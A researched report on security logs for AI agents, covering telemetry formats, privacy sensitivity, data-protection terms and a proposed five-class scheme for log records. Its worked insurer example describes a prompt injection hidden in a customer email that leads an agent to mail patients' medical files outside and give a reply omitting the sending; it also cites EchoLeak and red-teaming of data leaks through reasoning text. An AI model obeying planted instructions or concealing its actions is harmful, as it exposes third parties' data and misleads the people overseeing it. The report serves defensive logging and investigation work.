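# Security logs of AI agents: privacy classes, separation of purposes, and rules for retention and access

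## What an AI agent's logs record and who uses them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle claims. While an agent works, the software around it writes logs, which record what people asked for, what the agent read and what it did. Engineers use these logs to find faults and control costs. Security staff use them to catch attacks and to work out afterwards what went wrong.

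Security logs matter more for agents than for most software because agents take instructions from text. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email or a web page, which is called prompt injection, and an agent that reads the text may carry it out. The log is then often the only record of what happened, but it may also contain a customer's letters, a diagnosis or a database password. A company that keeps everything creates a second store of its most sensitive data, yet it needs some logs to determine what an attacker took. Few companies seem to have settled how to run agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them.

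### How an agent works

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper finds this loop in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and in several similar programs.

The cycle starts with an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, gathers the agent's standing instructions, tool descriptions, the session history and any relevant memory from earlier sessions, and builds a system prompt, *p*ₛ, from them. It puts *p*ₛ and the user's request, *p*ᵤ, into a message list, M = [*p*ₛ, *p*ᵤ]. In each round, the model reads all of M and produces an output *x*, which the runtime appends to M. If *x* is a request to use a tool, the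 runtime runs the tool and appends the result as well. The rounds continue until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds, and the runtime then sends a reply to the user.

Each of these steps can leave a record: the account that made the request, the memory the runtime fetched, the model's input and output, and the name of each tool with its inputs and results. Because the model's input keeps earlier content as it grows, a medical file that enters in round two is part of the input in every later round, and a logger that stores model inputs stores the file again each time. The user sees little of this. Pirch and colleagues point out that sensitive data may sit in intermediate messages that nobody meant to display.

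### Logs, traces, content and metadata

Most of the vocabulary comes from software monitoring. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains vendor-neutral formats for monitoring data, uses *telemetry* for all data that a system emits about its own behaviour. Strictly, a *log* is a message with a timestamp. A *span* describes one operation, such as a single call to a model, with its name and timing. A *trace* links the spans of one request under a root span that represents the whole request. A *metric* is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. In everyday speech, "the logs" covers all of these, and a single entry is a log record.

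The most important distinction for privacy is between content and metadata. *Content* is what people and programs wrote or read: prompts, outputs, reasoning text, tool inputs and results, documents and screenshots. *Metadata* is the other facts about an event, such as its time, account, tool name, size and outcome. Engineers often use "metadata" more broadly. OpenTelemetry's *Glossary* defines it as any labelled value attached to telemetry, which would include a field containing an entire prompt.

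By default, OpenTelemetry's formats generally record details about an agent's activity but leave out the content. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* show the same model call with content capture off and on. With capture off, the record gives the provider, the model, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out (52 and 47), and the reason the model stopped. With capture on, it also includes the full instructions, the user's request for a joke and the joke. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still under development, make recording messages and instructions opt-in and warn that messages are "likely to contain sensitive information". Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a default record of a search identifies the data source but omits the query.

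In one of the project's examples, a user asks about the weather in Paris and the agent calls a weather tool. The tool's span contains only the tool's name, type and call number. The tool's answer, "rainy, 57°F", appears in the span of the next model call, as part of its input. Anyone who wants to keep tool results out of a log therefore has to check the model calls too.

### An example: the insurer's claims agent

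Suppose an insurer uses an agent to help its claims handlers. A handler asks it to summarise a new email from a customer. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to collect the medical files held under the customer's policy and send them to an address outside the company. The agent follows the instruction. The insurer has content capture switched on, and its systems write ten records.

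| No. | Time | Record | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Root span: task starts | Handler's account name and network address; agent version; trace number | None |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | Span: first model call | Model name; 1,150 tokens in, 40 out | Standing instructions; handler's request for a summary; call to the mail tool |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Span: mail tool reads a message | Tool name; call number; 18 kB; success | Customer's name, address and account of an accident; the hidden instruction |
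| 4 | 09:14:09 | Span: second model call | 2,900 tokens in, 210 out | Content of records 2 and 3 again; summary of the model's reasoning; call to the medical-records tool |
| 5 | 09:14:10 | Log line: first lookup fails | Time-out error | Debugging text with the whole request, including the access token (in effect a password) for the database |
| 6 | 09:14:12 | Span: second lookup succeeds | Tool name; policy number; three files returned | Diagnoses and treatment of three people insured under the policy |
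| 7 | 09:14:19 | Span: third model call | 11,400 tokens in, 160 out | All messages so far, medical files included; call to the mail tool |
| 8 | 09:14:21 | Span: mail tool sends a message | Outside address; 640 kB attachment; rule that permitted sending; success | Message text; attached medical files |
| 9 | 09:14:25 | Span: fourth model call, task ends | 11,700 tokens in, 90 out | All messages so far; reply to the handler, which summarises the email and omits the sending |
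| 10 | 10:00:00 | Metric for the past hour | 412 tasks; 1,630 tool calls; 1.2% errors; 38 messages sent outside | None |

The medical files appear in four of the ten records. The access token appears in one, and turning off content capture would not remove it, because that setting does not affect ordinary log lines. The two right-hand columns are not always clearly separate. The outside address in record 8 is delivery metadata to a mail system, but the same address is content in record 7 because the model wrote it as an input to a tool. Later sections cover how sensitive each record is and how to sort such records into classes.

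### Who holds a copy

The *user*, here the claims handler, has only the request and the final reply. With a personal assistant, the user has the detailed logs instead. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a test machine and compared the disk before and after each action. They found transcripts with messages, tool calls and results in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript, but the separate runtime logs disappeared after 24 hours.

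The *deploying organisation*, the insurer, can hold all ten records. The *model provider* receives the inputs of records 2, 4, 7 and 9 and generates the outputs, so the medical files reach it at 09:14:19, although nobody at the insurer decided to send them there. *Tool providers* have the data that their own tools handle. The mail service has the messages behind records 3 and 8, and the operator of the medical database has the two lookups. A *monitoring vendor*, a company that stores and searches telemetry for others, receives whatever the insurer exports to it. The three people whose diagnoses are in the log have none of these records and probably do not know that the log exists.

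These parties can also learn different things from what they hold. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial adviser's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can collect prompts, logs and tool records but cannot inspect the model. The provider can examine the model and its training data. A regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. In this example, the provider can explain what happened with high confidence, the firm with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence. These levels are illustrative, not measured, but it is hard to dispute that no single party has the whole record and that no standard procedure yet obliges a provider to disclose its share.

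### Detecting, investigating, proving

*Detecting* means noticing an attack, preferably while it is still under way. Wang and colleagues distinguish two families of methods. One uses explicit signals, such as the order and timing of steps or the flow of data between them. The other uses a language model to read a longer stretch of the record and judge whether the behaviour fits the task. A signal-based detector might flag record 8 from metadata alone, because an attachment was sent to an unfamiliar address nine seconds after a medical lookup. A language-model monitor would compare record 8 with the request in record 2, which asked only for a summary, or find the planted instruction in record 3. It would have to read the customer's email to do so. How much security a company loses by restricting access to content depends largely on how well signal-based methods detect attacks without it.

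*Investigating* starts after an alarm and aims to establish the cause and the extent of the damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. System factors lie in training, standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information that the agent encounters. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, though the label does not imply a human-like mind. The insurer's incident has all three kinds of cause, and each needs a different repair: nothing screened the incoming mail, someone planted text in it, and the model treated a customer's text as an order.

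EchoLeak is a similar, real case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices describe what happened but omit the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. An investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning text, and documentation of the defences before and after the repair.

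*Proving who did what* requires stronger evidence, since the findings must survive a challenge from a court, a regulator or the other side of a contract. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each action back to its origin and placing it on a scale according to whether the user ordered it, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it alone, or the evidence is inconclusive. Without its content, the insurer's log shows that the handler's account opened the task and that 19 seconds later the task mailed a large attachment to a stranger. On that metadata alone, the handler is the obvious suspect. Records 2 and 3 clear the handler, but a privacy officer would want to delete them early.

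Investigators usually can't replace a log by rerunning the task. When Gruber and Hilgert held fixed every variable they controlled, the agent OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. For example, a request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a text file. If nobody logged the text that the model read, it is usually lost once the request ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the provider may also have updated or retired the model in the meantime. They add that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned.

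### What investigators ask for and what logs contain

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information. Activity logs cover every input and output of the model and of the components around it, with timestamps, locations and identifiers for users and sessions. System documentation covers the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, what errors occurred and what the tool collects about the user. They propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that companies keep the complete logs, at least for an initial period, to show investigators on request. *FALC* (2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, also includes evidence from outside the system under examination. For the insurer, that might mean the records of the server that received the stolen files.

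These lists are broad. Ezell and colleagues base theirs on what could help identify a cause, and they give no figures on how often an investigation fails because a particular record is missing. They acknowledge that storage costs and privacy are reasons to log less.

What logs contain in practice is a separate matter. Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging approaches from the research literature along three dimensions:

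- *Where to log*: the task as a whole, individual calls to models and tools, or traffic between agents and other components.
- *What to log*: the context of the work, inputs and results, measurements such as time and token use, reasoning, and permissions.
- *How to log*: from inside the agent's own software, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary such as a gateway or the operating system.

These systems commonly log inputs, results and measurements, but less often log reasoning and permissions. A log can therefore easily contain a lot of customers' text but few of the facts needed to decide who was at fault. Leaving out permissions is a poor choice, because a note of the rule that allowed record 8 would reveal almost nothing private and would help considerably in settling responsibility.

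Missing reasoning text is less clearly a loss. Several providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and Gruber and Hilgert cite tests in which models' accounts of their reasoning often omitted the cues that had shaped their answers. The summary in record 4 is therefore a useful lead but weak proof. Logging from inside the agent's software captures the most context, but only if the software exposes it. Interception at a boundary captures less context but can record actions missing from the internal log. Keeping both logs also allows them to be compared, and a tool call that appears in only one may be a sign of tampering.

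### Data protection terms

The legal terms come mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In the insurer's log, this includes information about the handler, the customer and the three patients, in metadata as well as content. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller of its claims data, and a monitoring vendor that only stores and searches logs under the insurer's instructions is a processor. A model provider is often a processor too, but it may become a controller for any purpose it sets itself.

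*Pseudonymised* data are personal data that nobody can attribute to a particular person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. If the insurer replaces the handler's account name with a code and stores the key securely elsewhere, record 1 is pseudonymised but remains personal data in the insurer's hands. *Anonymous* data do not relate to anyone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Record 10 is probably anonymous. Technical writers often use the word more loosely. Ezell and colleagues, for example, recommend keeping "anonymized user and session identifiers", but an identifier that still links one person's sessions together would usually count as pseudonymised in law.

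## What makes a log record sensitive

The patients' diagnoses and the database token in the insurer's log are dangerous for different reasons. Anyone who copied the token could open the medical database, even though the token itself contains nothing about anyone's private life. People call both "sensitive", but a measure that reduces one danger, such as turning off content capture, may not reduce the other.

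A definition needs to mention the reader as well as the record. A record is sensitive, for a given reader, to the extent that the reader could use it to cause harm that they could not have caused without it. Let *H*(*K*) be the expected harm from a reader who has the information *K*. The sensitivity of a record *r* for that reader is then

*S*(*r*) = *H*(*K* + *r*) − *H*(*K*).

Harm here includes lost money, danger, embarrassment and breach of confidence, and the victim may be a company. Record 3 is barely sensitive for the customer who wrote the email but may be quite sensitive for the customer's employer.

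Log records can reveal more together than they do separately. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a guest mentions having been the first person to confess to that priest. Someone who hears only one of these remarks learns little, but someone who hears both knows that the guest confessed to murder. A log holds thousands of records that a reader can combine in the same way, so rating each line separately can badly understate what a reader of the whole log would learn.

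### Five sources of sensitivity

Some records *identify a person*. Record 1 does so with the handler's account name, but a rare combination of facts can also identify someone without a name. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model*, which concerns a catalogue of genetic research data, gives the example of a 24-year-old man from a minority group with breast cancer. Whether such metadata are personal data under the GDPR depends partly on the cost, time and technology needed to link them to a person.

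Records 3 and 6 *reveal content*, the danger most people think of first. The trace number in record 1 *links events* by tying the handler's login to the email, the lookups and the outgoing message. Events can be linked even without a name. If the insurer gave each handler a random code and kept it unchanged for a year, the code would link a year of one person's work, and revealing once whose code it was would identify that person in all of those records.

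Other records let a reader *infer* facts that they don't contain. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models from six families the invented records of three people, along with a rule against disclosing anyone else's data to the logged-in user, and then asked for that data indirectly. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on refused to answer for 75% of those who had one and 25% of those who did not. A refusal therefore triples the odds that the person has a diagnosis. A log that recorded only the question and the outcome "refused" would reveal this, and a filter that searches for names and numbers would find nothing to remove.

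Finally, a record can *grant power*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between holding a credential, such as a password or token, and having authority for a particular action. With an agent, the user makes the request, the model chooses the action and the runtime holds the credential. A database that checks only the credential will serve anyone who copies it from record 5. Unlike the sensitivity of a diagnosis, this kind can end quickly, because the insurer can cancel a token.

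### Credentials in real transcripts

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often credentials end up in agent logs. The two Intel engineers searched every transcript of one coding agent, Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, on the first author's workstation. The transcripts covered 45 sessions of real work between April and October 2026 and held 102,233 records. They looked for the formats of GitHub, Amazon Web Services and Slack tokens, the opening lines of private keys, and text that assigns a password.

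The search matched 1,326 records, or 1.3% of the total, in 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these were prompts that a human had written, so a filter on what people type would have caught about 3% of the matches. The other 97% were the agent's own text, made up of 654 messages and 628 inputs to tools. Agents repeat a secret in their messages and then put it into commands. The search also found 208 high-confidence token matches in 11 sessions. These were copies of just five distinct tokens, about 42 each on average, so cancelling those five would have made all the copies useless.

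One person's transcripts are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, and Khan and Kumar K S call their work an "existence and magnitude pilot". The developer mainly tested hardware and built internal tools, and a few reused tokens probably account for several of the affected sessions, so 16 in 45 is a poor estimate for other companies or even for other developers at Intel. Pattern matching can also flag a line that sets a password to "changeme" in an example file, and it can miss a real secret that has no fixed format. The engineers checked samples from another of their classifiers by hand but report no such check for credentials. The 208 high-confidence matches are therefore firmer evidence than the 1,326, and they are enough to show that a secret can spread widely after a person enters it once.

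### Sensitivity as a matter of type

The usual approach treats sensitivity as a property of the type of data, so health data count as sensitive, postcodes less so and error codes hardly at all. The GDPR works partly this way, with stricter rules for special categories such as health, and so do most classification schemes that organisations publish. In terms of the definition above, this approach holds the reader and their other knowledge fixed at some plausible level and rates only *r*.

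Software can apply such a rule when it writes a record, before anyone knows who will read it. The rule is also nearly correct for credentials, because a working database token is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and software can often recognize it by its format.

### Sensitivity as a matter of context

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes the main alternative. On this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from, and secrecy has no special value in itself. A later article lists five parameters that anyone must specify before judging a flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidence or a court order.

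When the medical database sends a diagnosis to a claims handler, the subject is a patient, the sender is the records service, the recipient is the claims handler, and the condition is that the claim requires it. When the logger copies the same diagnosis into record 6 of the insurer's log, the subject and the type stay the same, but the recipients are now engineers and perhaps a monitoring vendor, and the condition is that somebody left content capture on. A rating by type gives both flows the same score, although most patients would expect the first and object to the second.

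The theory starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, so a new flow is not always a violation. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that people must always "trade" privacy for security, since a flow that security requires may be appropriate. On this view, an investigator who opens record 3 to find the planted instruction may not infringe the customer's privacy, though the customer would have a better complaint if a sales team opened it.

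Two large survey experiments by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin support the descriptive part of contextual integrity. Participants judged short scenarios in which the theory's five parameters varied, and all five affected their judgments. When a scenario left some parameters out, people filled the gaps differently, so a survey that asks only whether health data are sensitive is hard to interpret. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, accepts that this has become perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

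The five parameters leave out how the recipient uses the information, which is an important omission for logs. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum has come to think it may be necessary, partly because a company can acquire data simply by buying the firm that holds them. With logs, the same problem can arise without a takeover. An engineer may legitimately receive a record to investigate an attack and later use it to rate the handler's performance, and none of the original five parameters would have changed.

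### Four hard cases

A file name is metadata to a file system, but "dismissal_letter_J_Moreau.docx" reveals the contents of the letter to anyone who sees the name, while "final_v3.pdf" reveals nothing. A scheme based on types has to restrict every file name because some are revealing, or accept that some secrets will get through. Khan and Kumar K S chose restriction. For export, their system replaces each file path with a code and keeps the key on the developer's machine. An investigator can still see that the agent read a file and later sent the same file, but must ask for the key to learn which file it was. Applying contextual integrity would mean judging each name by its meaning and its recipient, which is more accurate, but someone or something would have to read every name.

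A *sequence of tool names* may be sensitive even though each name is only a fact about software. The closest evidence comes from telephone records. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) examined records of who called whom and when, but not what they said. The study had 823 participants (The Verge, *It’s easy to mine sensitive data from call records, study shows*). It found that the records were densely interconnected, trivial to re-identify and sufficient for sensitive inferences. One participant's calls to a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a heart monitor hotline suggested an irregular heartbeat, and another's calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's helpline suggested that they owned a semi-automatic rifle (Stanford News, 2016).

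In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes, the study's researchers call their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and their automated methods effective but rather basic. The study's percentages would not carry over to agents, but the mechanism should. A tool name such as "medical_records_lookup" is revealing even without the directory needed to link a phone number to a cardiologist. How much a sequence of tool calls discloses depends on whose activity it records. The insurer's handlers look up medical files all day, so their tool names mostly describe their job. A personal assistant that books clinics, orders prescriptions and moves money would leave a log much closer to a phone record, or even more revealing.

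*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* gives two reasons to doubt the common claim that metadata are the less invasive option. Machine learning can recover sensitive facts from patterns, and people use the word "metadata" very broadly, as OpenTelemetry's glossary does.

A *hashed email address* is a fixed-length string computed from the address by a function that nobody can directly reverse. The same address always gives the same string, so a person with a list of two million customers can hash every address in seconds and look for a match. If the insurer adds a secret value, called a salt, before hashing, outsiders can no longer do this, but the insurer still can, and the string still links all of one customer's records. The hash is therefore pseudonymised at best, whatever its label in the database.

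Contextual integrity also has trouble here. Nissenbaum concedes that her theory does not readily handle "data primitives", such as mouse clicks and bare coordinates, because norms attach to meanings and these data have no meaning until someone interprets them. A hash looks just as meaningless to most readers, but a scheme based on types can at least record where it came from and treat it as an identifier.

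A *model's summary of a private letter* can differ in sensitivity from the letter itself. Suppose a customer sends an insurer eight pages about a back injury, a divorce and a drinking problem. The summary "asks for a call on Tuesday" is nearly harmless, but "possible alcohol dependency, may affect liability" is arguably worse than the letter, because it puts the most damaging point into one searchable line and presents it as a finding. If the insurer's software rates summaries as ordinary model output, it will underrate that line. If each summary inherits the rating of its source, the software will overrate the request for a call, which is the less harmful mistake.

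An output that inherits the highest sensitivity rating among its inputs can still be rated too low when the model combines sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested agents that gather individually harmless fragments from several tools and may assemble them into a sensitive conclusion. On 1,000 test cases, the average leakage rate in the final responses of four models was 89.4% with reasoning off and 81.4% with it on. The benchmark targets this failure, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. The results still show that an output can deserve a higher rating than any of its inputs, so a sensible rule would make the highest input rating the output's minimum.

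### Reasoning text

Reasoning text is the hardest case, partly because developers often assume that nobody will see it. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,160 prompts, using 20 invented user profiles of 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions. Each prompt gave the model a profile, a task such as booking a restaurant, and a question about whether to share one field. It also told the model to write placeholders instead of personal data in its reasoning. The eight reasoning models compared mostly ignored this instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of reasoning traces contained at least one real value, with six of the eight models close to 50%, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder.

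In a smaller test on three models, Green and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The answers' privacy score improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces with private data rose by about 12. A company that checks only its agent's answers could therefore conclude that privacy was improving while its log grew more sensitive.

The problem persists in newer models. Otroshi Shahreza found that between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, exposed protected records only in the reasoning. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. His prompts were deliberate attempts to extract data, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. However, Olmo 3 7B Think also reproduced protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

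Having the provider return only a summary of the reasoning does not help much either. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested models that had been told to guard a password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed it in its answers but often did in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returned. The insurer's record 4 contains such a summary, and someone sorting records by type might easily file it under diagnostics.

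All these experiments used invented data and automatic checks for leaks. Their results are consistent enough to justify treating reasoning text as at least as sensitive as anything the model has read. Removing private data from the log is easier than removing it from the reasoning itself. When Green and colleagues anonymised the reasoning before the model answered, the agent became less useful. A logger can redact its stored copy after the answer has been sent, which doesn't affect the user, though an investigator may later need the removed data.

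### Whether fixed classes can work for agents

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026 with 30 experts from universities, industry and government. It argues that existing taxonomies of sensitive data are insufficient for agents because they treat sensitivity as fairly fixed and built in, while an agent's data become sensitive through context and inference. If a user declines an agent's suggestion to go for a run, the agent may have learned something about the user's health. Frequent requests to read messages aloud suggest poor eyesight. A burglar can use a schedule of pet-care deliveries to work out when a house is empty. An agent's memory adds to the risk because it keeps facts that someone may later combine in ways nobody foresaw.

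The article presents expert judgement and examples and does not measure how often a taxonomy fails, but the findings on telephone records, refusals and reasoning text support its premise. The experts disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to discard contextual integrity because agents work in settings that have no settled norms yet, while others wanted to keep its central idea and change how people apply it.

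A defender of coarse classes can accept nearly all of this. Software has to store each record as soon as it is written, and a full contextual judgement on each of several million records a day is not feasible. Nissenbaum herself allows that in a carefully defined setting it may make sense to sort information into two categories with different restrictions, such as giving fewer people access to records of mental disorders. Jenkins and colleagues also recommend role-based access to incident records and retention rules that separate routine interactions from evidence for regulators. Applying such rules requires first sorting the records into classes of some kind.

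The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a privacy class should determine. The critics are right that a class can't determine whether a disclosure is acceptable, because that depends on the recipient and the use. But a class can set the minimum protection for a record, while separate rules govern who may read it and why. This should work tolerably well for the insurer, which has a known set of tools and perhaps a dozen people who read its logs. It will work less well for a personal assistant that moves between a user's health, work and family in one afternoon.

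Even the insurer would need a rule for classifying combinations of records. A single tool name can go in a low-sensitivity class, but a month of one handler's tool names, in order and under one code, belongs with the records that identify people.

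## Sorting agent logs into sensitivity classes

To protect its log, the insurer needs a short list of classes that software can assign as it writes each record. Makers of browsers and operating systems have sorted telemetry into classes for years, and newer standards for agent telemetry add more. These schemes use different criteria: how personal the data are, how much the vendor needs them, where they came from, or whether they contain anyone's exact words.

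### What the published schemes sort on

Mozilla's *Data Collection* sorts data into four categories, mainly by how personal they are. Category 1 covers technical data, such as the operating system and crashes. Category 2 covers interaction data, such as clicks and session lengths. Category 3 covers stored content and communications, such as saved web addresses, notes and files. Category 4 covers highly sensitive or clearly identifying data, such as names, payment details and voice recordings. Mozilla's products may collect categories 1 and 2 by default if users can turn collection off. Released products may not collect category 3 by default without prior approval, and category 4 always requires approval, advance notice, consent and an opt-out.

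Mozilla also places combined data in category 4 if the combination could identify someone, as crash logs and saved web addresses might. In a guide of the same name for Firefox engineers, Mozilla calls the separation between a browser's code number and its user "not a strong guarantee", and therefore generally limits ordinary telemetry to low-sensitivity data. Category 4 is too broad for agent logs because it groups phone numbers with screen captures, and an investigator often needs to know whose account opened a task without reading what that person wrote.

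Microsoft divides Windows diagnostic data into required and optional. Required data is the minimum that keeps a device reliable, secure and operating normally, and everything else is optional. When a crash produces a memory dump, the required data records that the dump exists but leaves out its contents. Microsoft acknowledges that those contents, a copy of memory at the moment of the crash, may unintentionally include parts of a file the user had open. Agent logs could use the same division, with error codes in a widely readable log and debugging text in a more restricted one.

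However, whether data is needed is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. Microsoft's *Optional diagnostic data for Windows 11 and Windows 10* lists battery capacity and the colour of the computer's case at the same level as browsing history and documents that may have caused a crash.

The same page maps each type of data to ISO/IEC 19944-1, an international standard that gives cloud companies common names for categories and uses of data. The categories depend largely on where the data come from. A user number counts as account data and a device number as connectivity data, while the sender's network address counts as "cloud service provider data", as do event names and version numbers. A company therefore can't tell from the category how sensitive the data are. The standard's list of uses is more helpful for security logs, because it lets a company state separately what it may do with each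 type of data. Microsoft, for example, does not use crash dumps to personalise or promote products.

OpenTelemetry assigns each field a requirement level, from "required" to "opt-in". Messages, search queries, and the inputs and results of tools are opt-in. An opt-in field is not always sensitive, since OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they are large. The default record can also reveal a lot, because it includes a conversation ID whenever the software has one readily available, and that ID links everything in a session.

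For content, OpenTelemetry describes three patterns:

- Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
- Record them on the spans, which suits test systems or a telemetry store that already complies with privacy rules.
- Store them elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data, because the content store can then have its own access controls.

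These are recommendations, and they have changed. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let software capture prompts as long as users could turn capture off. OpenTelemetry asks existing software not to switch versions by default, so two products can both follow its conventions but treat prompts differently. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the conventions still had no official release on 21 August 2026.

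### How the providers divide their data

OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts and responses, from metadata derived from that content, such as the outputs of classifiers that look for misuse. A third group, system data, covers account details, billing and usage statistics that contain no customer content. Any scheme for agents should include derived metadata, because a label such as "self-harm: likely" reveals something about a person even if it doesn't quote them. System data can also be more revealing than the name suggests, because they include support requests and the "structured output schema", the list of fields that a customer wants the model to fill in. A field named "hiv_status" would show that the customer is collecting data on HIV status.

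Anthropic separates its logs mainly by whether they include content. According to its course for administrators, audit logs record who did what and when, but not prompts or outputs. The Compliance API, through which a customer's security tools fetch records, can return conversations and files as well as audit events, depending on the product. According to *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, Claude Enterprise customers can fetch chats and agent sessions with their tool calls, but customers of the Claude Platform, on which developers build their own agents, get no conversation content. If the insurer had built its claims agent on that platform, the insurer would have to log the content itself.

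Metadata-only logs can still identify people. The metadata exported by Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, always includes members' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect.

The most detailed division is in the telemetry of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Anthropic records the length of a prompt but not its text, and the size of a tool's input but not the input. Separate switches turn on logging of prompts, responses, tool details, tool content and complete model requests. A generic placeholder replaces the names users gave to their own tools. When the model refuses a request, the log shows whether the refusal had a recognised category, but not which one. Anthropic also leaves out a hash of the company's settings by default, because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. The default record does include the email address of anyone signed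 in with an account.

### A five-class scale

The working scale below was developed for this report, and no standards body has adopted it. It keeps Mozilla's ascending order but separates identity from content, as the providers do, and puts the most dangerous content in its own class.

| Class | Fields | Examples | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aggregate measurements | Counts, averages and rates over many events | 412 tasks in an hour; 1.2% errors | No single event or person is visible, provided the groups are large |
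| 2. Event metadata under pseudonyms | Time, tool name, size, outcome, permission rule, coded user and session numbers | User 7f3a, mail tool, 18 kB, success | Single events are visible and the code links them, but naming the user takes a separate key |
| 3. Identifying metadata | Account names, email and network addresses, policy numbers | The handler's account name | The reader can tell who was involved without a key |
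| 4. Content | Prompts, outputs, reasoning, tool inputs and results, documents, screenshots, other free text | The handler's request; a customer's email | The reader learns what people wrote, and nobody can list in advance what that might be |
| 5. Restricted content | Credentials; health data and other special categories | The database token; the diagnoses | A single record can cause serious harm |

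The class numbers set a default level of protection and do not rank every record by harm. For example, a network address in class 3 could expose a whistleblower and so do more harm than a question about the weather in class 4. Class 5 also combines two kinds of data that a company should handle differently. The insurer can delete a token from its log immediately with little loss, but it may need the medical files to tell three patients what the thief took.

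### Rules for assigning a class

1. *Classify fields before records.* The tool's name, the size of its result and the result itself get separate classes, even when the software writes them in one span. This takes work, but it is feasible on a large scale. Microsoft's *Windows 11, version 26H1 required diagnostic data events and fields* documents the required data of a whole operating system field by field.

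2. *Let the highest class govern a mixed record.* If a record *r* has fields *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, its class is *C*(*r*) = max(*c*(*f*₁), …, *c*(*f*ₙ)). If the software stores the fields separately, each part keeps its own class.

3. *Treat free text as class 4 until someone has checked it.* Free text is any field that can hold arbitrary words, including error messages and file names. Anthropic applies a strict form of this rule when it exports a company's Claude Code settings. Numbers, yes-or-no values and words from a fixed list mostly pass unchanged, and nearly every other value becomes a placeholder.

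4. *Let summaries and scores inherit the class of their source, unless someone shows that they are safe.* One test is to go through the possible values and consider what each would reveal. The number of tokens in a medical file usually passes. A label with the values "pregnant" and "not pregnant" fails, and so does a free-text summary, since nobody can list its values.

5. *Reassess the class when records are linked.* For a set of records *D*, the class is the higher of the highest class in the set and the class of what a reader could infer from the whole. This is the reason for putting a month of one handler's tool names in class 3, although each name alone is class 2.

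6. *If two people disagree, use the higher class.* Mozilla does this when the author and the reviewer of a change to Firefox assign different categories.

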